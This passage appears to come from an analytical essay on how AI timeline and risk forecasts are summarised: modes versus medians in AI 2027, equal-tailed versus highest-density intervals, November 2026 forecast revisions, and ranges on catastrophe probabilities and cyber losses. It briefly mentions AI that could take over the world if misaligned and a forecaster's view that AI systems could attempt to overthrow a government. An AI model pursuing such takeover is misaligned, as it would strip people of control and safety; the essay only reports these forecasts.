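His own forecast concerns transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038 and the 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The upper end is about eight times the median wait of 12 years and the lower end is a quarter of that wait, so the forecast is skewed even on a logarithmic scale. A curve made of two lognormal halves that meet at the median can match all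 three figures. Its 80 percent highest-density interval runs from a few months to about 48 years, so reporting that interval instead would halve the upper end of his range.

The argument for a range is strong, but an equal-tailed range can mislead readers in a way that Ord doesn't discuss. A reader who imagines a flat distribution between 2027 and 2051, with 10 percent of the probability on either side, would put the chance of arrival before January 2033 at about 30 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at 63 percent. Ord's imagined policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", makes a mistake of this kind, and Ord concedes that the phrase undersells the forecast.

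### Objections to headlining the range

One commenter on the essay said that distributions are very hard to explain to friends, and that most people had found "between 2030 and 2040" too vague to be useful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. His wording consists of two one-sided statements and avoids the far tail.

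Another reader proposed reporting the quartiles and the median, because American universities publish their students' admission test scores in a similar way. Kokotajlo's lower quartile is in late 2028, since 27 percent of his probability lies before the end of that year, and his upper quartile is in 2036. "Late 2028 to 2036, median 2030" is short enough for a headline and does not depend on how his probability is distributed after 2037. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse most people even more than two.

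The upper end of the 80 percent range can also be too remote to be useful. A reader noted that the AI Futures Project's 80 percent ranges for superintelligence run from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Eli Lifland. No evidence available today can distinguish 2165 from 2195, so the gap between these dates is a poor measure of how much the two forecasters disagree.

One commenter, who gave full automation of AI research a 50 percent chance within five years, argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would make more difference in that case. This advice is compatible with a broad forecast, since it depends on how much an action achieves in each case as well as on the probabilities. Another commenter objected that Ord's milestone combines several vague ones that could be reached years apart. Ord replied that a precise definition would be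 less useful for planning. For example, a forecast for the automation of 99 percent of remote jobs depends on how hard the last 1 percent is, which may have little to do with the dangers he cares about. But if the milestone is vague, nobody can check afterwards whether the outcome fell inside the range.

### How AI 2027's mode became a prediction

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of AI 2027, explained the choice of year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* when the scenario came out in April 2025. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying.

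Lifland defended the scenario format in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety. He said that a concrete scenario gives other people a starting point for their own views and feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The mode suits a scenario because a story has to happen at a particular time.

Some readers of Ord's essay found it misleading to set the scenario in 2027, given medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. One suggested 2029 or 2030, so that the scenario would stay relevant for longer and its writers would not look foolish after 2027. Lifland answered that building a scenario on the mode seemed fine to him as long as the mode lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. He added that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started, and that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view.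 He conceded that pushing for a date between their two views would probably have been reasonable. Another commenter thought that warning people about an early arrival, even an unlikely one, might be more prudent than choosing a cautious date.

Lifland's condition about percentiles is sensible, and Kokotajlo's mode meets it. The condition about openness was harder to meet, because the title gave the year but not the medians. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note near the top of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

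Journalists then compared the old mode with different kinds of new statistics. After the group released a new model in December 2025, *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists this article among several that wrongly implied confidence in 2027. Other articles, including one in the *Guardian*, compared the old modal year with the new model's output. The model's website added to the confusion because it showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, and several journalists took them for Kokotajlo's view.

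The group now distinguishes three statistics: the modal year, the median arrival date and the *arrival date with median parameters*, which is the model's output when every input is set to its median.

The choice of statistic changes how far the forecast seems to have moved between April 2025 and early 2026. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does in its own charts.

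| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his new median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Old mode with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

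The articles were right that both forecasters expected a later arrival than before. Even the first row may compare forecasts of different events, because the note in AI 2027 concerns artificial general intelligence, whereas Lifland has said that the mode referred to a superhuman coder, which he expected about a year earlier.

It also matters whether a statistic comes from the model or from the group's *all-things-considered* forecasts, which adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was about 1.5 years later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier, because he thought the model's last stretch before TED-AI was too slow.

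The mode is also less stable than the median. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post in 2026 noticed that Kokotajlo's modal year had changed from 2027 to 2028, while his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had dropped only from 25 to 23 percent. When two neighbouring years are nearly tied for most likely, a small revision can move the mode by a year.

### Chains of most-likely steps

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, each continuing from the last. A scenario that gives every step its most likely duration tends to finish before the median finish date, because a step can be only a little shorter than its most likely duration but can be much longer.

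Suppose a milestone requires five steps in a row, with independent durations that all follow the density

$$f(t) = \frac{t}{\theta^2}\,e^{-t/\theta}, \qquad \theta = 0.5 \text{ years}.$$

Each step most likely takes half a year. Its median is 0.84 years and its mean is 1 year. The total time then follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.5, which gives these values:

| Summary | Years | Probability of finishing by then |
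|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five modes | 2.5 | 3% |
| Sum of the five medians | 4.2 | 33% |
| Mode of the total | 4.5 | 41% |
| Median of the total | 4.8 | 50% |
| Mean of the total | 5.0 | 54% |

If every step takes its most likely time, the total is 2.5 years, but these distributions give only a 3 percent chance of finishing that soon. The most likely total is almost twice as long. Adding the medians also gives a date that is too early, though by much less. The arrival date computed from median parameters is a similar calculation, which is one reason it can differ from the median of the simulated dates.

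This result assumes that the durations of the five steps are independent. If one common factor, such as the general speed of AI progress, made all five steps equally fast or slow, the total would be five times the duration of a single step. Its mode would be 2.5 years, with a 26 percent chance of finishing by then, and its median would be 4.2 years, so adding the steps' modes or medians would correctly give the mode or median of the total. Steps in AI development probably share much of their uncertainty, which makes the bias smaller than in the table but does not remove it.

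The bias can also go the other way when a step is an event that may or may not happen. If a breakthrough has a 10 percent chance each month, "no breakthrough" is always the most likely next month, so a chain of most-likely months never contains one. Yet the chance of at least one within a year is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72 percent. Lifland raised this problem himself in a discussion of the scenario, saying the team had combined guesses about what was most likely next with judgements about what made the whole path plausible.

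A commenter on Ord's essay compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of steps, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name in advance. Six months is the better deadline, though the list is easier to discuss and criticise.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's medians moved later through 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Its December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Its April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Anthropic's revenue had grown rapidly. The August update by Lifland and colleagues made only slight changes.

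On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2029.

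The main new evidence was a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval describes past progress, not an arrival date. METR also guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress

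$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times as fast as its historical rate. They compared this with a simulation that roughly reproduces AI 2027, and found that reality was about five months ahead of the scenario.

Their methods give different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
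| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each gain in general capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first date is the median of the remaining simulations. In the second row, accounting for uncertainty in the inputs changes the date by two months. "February 2027 to mid-2028" is the spread of several central estimates, not a forecast range. Each method's date has its own uncertainty, so an 80 percent range would be wider.

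The group's forecast for TED-AI is a 35 to 65 percent chance of arrival before 2028. This is a range of probabilities for one deadline, so it is also not an interval for the date. The median date is before 2028 for a forecaster at 65 percent and later for one at 35 percent. The March 2026 forecast already had its 10th percentile in 2027, so a headline with the 80 percent range would have needed little correction in November, even though the medians moved by years. But that headline would not have shown the large rise in the probability of arrival by the end of 2027.

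The February date warrants caution. Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The filtered forecast therefore comes from a small set of extreme simulations, where assumptions about the tail matter most. A result this surprising may also mean something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what went wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of the input either. 凤凰网 reports that the published version of METR's report supports the 1.9 figure with a curve, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration.

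Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to expect later dates. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. The data cover one company over a few months, and the METR report concerns a different company. Still, Naam's data come from everyday work, which is closer than most benchmarks to what a superhuman researcher would have to do.

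The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed these forecasts in mid-November, thinks the group moved in the right direction but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50 percent chance. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Like Ord, he recommends plans that would work whether or not the milestone comes in 2027.

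Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on the subject in November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the published introduction to the lectures, gives no median or percentage range for the date. He expects much faster gains in capability within the next year or two, and thinks that AI systems could attempt to overthrow a government as early as next year. That is the earliest date he considers possible, but without a probability it is not a one-sided bound. A reader can't tell whether he gives it a 5 or a 40 percent chance, so it is not comparable to Lifland's median.

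### How forecasting sites and surveys draw ranges

Ord's essay reproduces several displays of AI forecasts that emphasise different features. Metaculus gives quartiles as its range and draws its community's forecast as a density curve, on which the peak is the most visible point. A widely used chart by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours clearly shows the average Metaculus forecast falling from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, but it leaves out the spread around each forecast.

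Epoch AI, a research organisation, summarised leading forecasts in 2023 with cumulative curves, which show the probability of arrival by each date. The equal-tailed 80 percent interval runs from the date at which a curve crosses 10 percent to the date at which it crosses 90 percent, and Ord found that every such interval on the chart was at least 50 years wide. The median is just as easy to find, where the curve crosses 50 percent. The mode is where the curve is steepest, which is hard to see, and the ends of a highest-density interval are two points with the same slope, which are even harder to find. The mode is easier to see on a density chart, where it is the peak. If part of the probability is on "never", the cumulative curve levels off below 100 percent, whereas few people would notice the missing probability on a density chart.

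Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their chart has a thin line for each researcher and a thick line for the aggregate, so readers can see how much of the aggregate's width comes from disagreement, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel quartiles don't show. The aggregate forecast of the time to arrival fell by about 30 percent in one year, but the 80 percent intervals still ran from years to centuries.

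Ord also shows 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (a researcher) and Ege Erdil (a co-founder of Epoch AI) of when 99 percent of remote jobs will be automated. The three density curves overlap heavily, although their medians are far apart.

The same contrast appears in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published at the end of November. Erdil gives a chance of about 20 percent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Both consider the difference fairly small. Their central dates seem much further apart, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

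Erdil's two answers concern different milestones. If they concerned the same milestone, a lognormal forecast that fitted both would have an 80 percent equal-tailed interval from under a year to more than two centuries, which seems too wide to be anyone's real view. A forecast with two scenarios fits better, with a one in five chance of an explosion before 2029 and a much slower path otherwise.

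## Ranges for AI risk estimates

Forecasts of AI risk often give the probability of a disaster instead of a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the medians were 2 and 10 percent. The institute says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That fits the figures for 2100, but the figures for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve. Few readers would notice the 2030 difference on a chart in percentage points.

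The institute's post gives no range around these medians. A range is harder to choose for a probability than for a date, because a probability cannot fall below zero and the plausible values of a small risk may span several powers of ten. Dollar losses share both features and have no natural upper limit.

### A risk of about 5 percent

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 5 percent but thinks the right figure could be several times lower or higher. A common way to express this uncertainty is a *beta distribution*, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Its density at a probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. With $a=1$ and $b=19$, the mean is 5 percent and the density is $19(1-p)^{18}$, which falls steadily from its peak at zero. An evaluator who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would reach this distribution after 18 trials without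 a failure.

The probability that the risk lies below $p$ is $1-(1-p)^{19}$, so the percentile with probability $q$ below it is

$$p_q = 1-(1-q)^{1/19}.$$

The median is 3.6 percent. The 90 percent highest-density interval starts at zero, where the density is highest, and ends at $1-0.1^{1/19}$, or 11.4 percent. The 90 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 0.3 to 14.6 percent.

Forecasters who work with small risks often use *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because equal steps on that scale are nearly equal proportional changes when $p$ is small. Converting the density to log-odds multiplies it by $p(1-p)$, which gives a curve proportional to $p(1-p)^{19}$. The curve peaks at 5 percent, the mean of the original distribution. Its 90 percent highest-density interval differs from both the equal-tailed interval and the highest-density interval on the probability scale.

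| 90 percent range | Ends | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-density, probability scale | 0 to 11.4% | 0% | 10% |
| Equal-tailed, either scale | 0.3 to 14.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Highest-density, log-odds scale | 0.4 to 18.3% | 7.8% | 2.2% |

The highest-density interval depends on the scale, as it does with years and log-years. Here, changing the scale moves the upper end from 11 to 18 percent, even though the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

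Readers can easily misread the lower ends of these intervals, taking "0 to 11 percent" as a finding that there may be no risk and "0.3 to 14.6 percent" as a finding that there is some. Any number of further clean trials would leave the density highest at zero, so the highest-density interval would still include zero. But after one failure, the distribution would be a beta with $a=2$ and $b=19$, and the highest-density interval would run from 0.5 to 18.4 percent. The equal-tailed interval excludes zero whatever the trials show, because a smooth distribution always has some probability between zero and its 5th percentile. It can start at zero only if the forecaster puts a probability of at least 5 percent on the risk being exactly zero.

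### When the uncertain quantity is a loss

A range for losses can leave out the most important part of the forecast, its upper tail. For example, if a forecast of the damage from cyberattacks is lognormal with a median of $100 million and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 2, its mean is $100e^{2^2/2}$, or $739 million.

| 80 percent range | Ends | Share of the expected loss from outcomes above the range |
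|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | $7.7 million to $1.3 billion | 76% |
| Highest-density | $6,000 to $540 million | 88% |

The highest-density interval does not contain the mean. An insurer or regulator who plans for the expected loss would therefore learn little from either interval unless the forecaster also reported the mean.

The mean also depends on the spread. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1 and the median stayed at $100 million, the mean would be only $165 million. A forecaster who is too sure about a skewed loss will usually also understate the expected loss.

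*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI assistance. Each estimate multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. Language models playing the role of security experts supplied most of the inputs. In two scenarios, the expected damage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts thought AI tools might slightly hinder skilled attackers, and that they also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline. Part of the apparent safety benefit therefore came from losing the baseline's long upper tail.

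Nine human experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The researchers turned the answers into beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities. A PERT distribution has a lowest value $l$, a mode $m$ and a highest value $h$, and its mean is $(l+4m+h)/6$. If the damage per attack is between $0.1 million and $10 million and most likely $0.5 million, the mean is $2.0 million, about four times the mode. The researchers asked for a most likely value because people find it easier to report than a mean, but they warn that combining modes directly is statistically unsound.

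Murray and colleagues' charts show the mean as a bar and the 50 percent equal-tailed interval as an error bar. For the human experts, the mean lies above the whole error bar. In a lognormal forecast, this happens when the upper quartile is more than about six times the lower one. A reader who expects the error bar to be centred on the mean will think the chart is wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

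The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives two points on a loss distribution instead of a range. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts' median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $70 billion, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more. If the forecast were lognormal, the 80 percent equal-tailed interval would be $41 billion to $120 billion, and the 80 percent highest-density interval would be $33 billion to $105 billion.

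### Whose uncertainty a published range describes

A range next to a risk estimate may describe one forecaster's uncertainty about the probability, disagreement among forecasters, or the precision of a panel's average. These three ranges can differ greatly, even for the same question.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) contains examples of the first two. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Each model also gave two bounds between which it was 90 percent confident that "the probability lies", which is a single forecaster's uncertainty. The prompt did not specify a highest-density or equal-tailed interval, so a model whose forecast matched the beta example above could correctly answer either 0 to 11.4 percent or 0.3 to 14.6 percent. The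 upper bound was on average 2.7 percentage points higher with maximum reasoning than with medium reasoning, while the best estimate hardly changed.

To measure disagreement among people, Kauk used the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. This equal-tailed interval includes zero because at least one researcher in twenty answered zero or very close to it. It describes the spread of answers across researchers, not any one researcher's uncertainty, and most may have had a fairly narrow range in mind.

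Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean as their own probability, for the same reason that a mixture of forecasts averages probabilities. The mean is 16 percent, three times the median. Averaging log-odds instead would reduce the influence of the high answers, but the log-odds of 0 percent are minus infinity, so a single answer of zero would make the combined probability zero.

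The language models' estimates were much closer together, with a median of 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their closeness is weak evidence that the risk is 10 percent, because estimates based on the same sources will be similar whether or not the sources are right. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

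A confidence interval for the panel's average is much narrower than the spread of the answers. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of their mean is $23/\sqrt{1321}$, or 0.63 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15.0 to 17.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the median runs from roughly the 47th to the 53rd percentile of the answers. People tend to give round numbers, so both ends of that interval could easily be 5 percent.

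The confidence interval also doesn't account for the effect of question wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, respondents received different versions of the question about extinction-like outcomes. The median was 5 percent for most versions and 10 percent for one, a larger gap than sampling error would likely produce.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of range for a panel of 272 experts. The panel estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm over five years without new safeguards, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. The interval shows how precisely the panel's mean is known, not how closely the experts agree, and individual experts may have answered 2 or 60 percent. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs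 and are not calibrated frequencies. Their threshold for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is also far lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the two surveys' percentages are not comparable.

Murray and colleagues deliberately combine two of these kinds of uncertainty: how unsure each expert is and how much the experts differ. For each simulated outcome, they pick one expert at random and draw every input from that expert's distributions. The error bars reflect both kinds of uncertainty but do not separate them.

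| Source | What the range describes | Level | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk, each language model's bounds | One model's uncertainty about the probability | 90% | Not specified |
| Kauk, researchers' answers | Disagreement among experts | 90% | Equal-tailed |
| Murray and colleagues, human experts | Uncertainty and disagreement combined | 50% | Equal-tailed |
| Saeri and colleagues | Precision of the panel's mean | 95% | Confidence interval |
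| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe risk | No range, medians only | None | None |

Group medians can also look like a range. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100, from any cause, a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. "Between 1 and 6 percent" accurately describes where the two medians lie, but it has no coverage level, and probably nobody in the tournament would have offered it as their own interval.

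### Does a range on a probability add anything?

A yes-or-no event happens or it doesn't, and there is a good argument that only the mean of the forecaster's distribution matters to a bet on it. If the forecaster's density over the unknown probability is $f(p)$, the chance of the event is

$$P(\text{event}) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp = \mathbb{E}[p].$$

A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $5 to the forecaster in the beta example. It is worth the same to someone with a beta distribution with $a=20$ and $b=380$, whose 90 percent range is only 3.3 to 6.9 percent, and to someone certain that the probability is 5 percent. The outcome also does not reveal whose range was better, because all three get the same score under any rule that uses only the event and the stated chance. On this view, the range adds nothing useful, and the median of 3.6 percent is the wrong number to quote.

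The argument is correct for one bet placed today, but it fails when the forecaster can learn something before deciding. Suppose trials can test the risk, and a safeguard costing 4 units would prevent a loss of 100.

| | Wide range ($a=1$, $b=19$) | Narrow range ($a=20$, $b=380$) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 5% | 5% |
| Estimate after 20 trials with no failure | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Estimate after 20 trials with three failures | 10% | 5.5% |
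| Most worth paying to learn the true risk first | 1.2 units | under 0.1 units |

If they had to decide today, both forecasters would buy the safeguard, since the expected loss of 5 units exceeds its cost. The one with the wide range has good reason to investigate first, because there is a fair chance that the risk will prove too small to justify the expense. Research has almost no value for the other, but readers cannot see this difference if the published estimate is only "5 percent".

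The range also matters when several events share one unknown probability. For example, 20 sites might use the same safeguard, with the same probability of failure at each site. If that probability is known to be 5 percent, the chance that five or more sites fail is 0.26 percent. Under the wide beta distribution, it is 2.7 percent, about ten times as high, because a weak safeguard would be weak at every site. The chance of at least one failure is lower under the wide distribution, at 51 percent compared with 64 percent.

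Ranges are harder to interpret for one-off events, though. Enough trials would reveal the true value of a failure rate, but enough evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction this century would eventually move the probability to 0 or 100 percent, so there is no fixed "true probability" for the range to contain. A range is meaningful only relative to a better estimate, such as the forecaster's own view after a year of research or the median of a well-informed panel. For example, if a forecaster says "5 percent, and I would be surprised if a year's research took me above 15", others can check that claim after a year. Kauk's prompt names no such reference point, which makes the models' bounds hard to interpret.

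### "0 to 11 percent" and "up to 15 percent"

Both phrases summarise the same beta distribution. A policymaker might take "0 to 11 percent" as a sign that experts can't rule out a negligible risk. They might also treat 11 percent as the worst case, although the forecast gives a 10 percent chance that the risk is higher. "Up to 15 percent" omits the low end and gives a larger number, so it may sound more alarming. It could also reassure, because upper bounds can draw attention to an event not happening, as Hohle and Teigen found in experiments. These readings are guesses, since the experiments did not compare these two phrases.

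*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a research summary from AI Impacts, offers fairly reassuring evidence for officials who may worry that any range will make them look unsure. Numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the number, as it should, but did not reduce their trust in the source.

The choice of range can matter more when a rule refers to its upper end. If a regulator requires extra safeguards whenever the top of the 90 percent range exceeds 12 percent, a forecaster can avoid the requirement by publishing the highest-density range, 0 to 11.4 percent, instead of the equal-tailed range for the same forecast, 0.3 to 14.6 percent. The choice would make no difference if the rule used a specific percentile or the probability that the risk exceeds 12 percent (here 8.8 percent).
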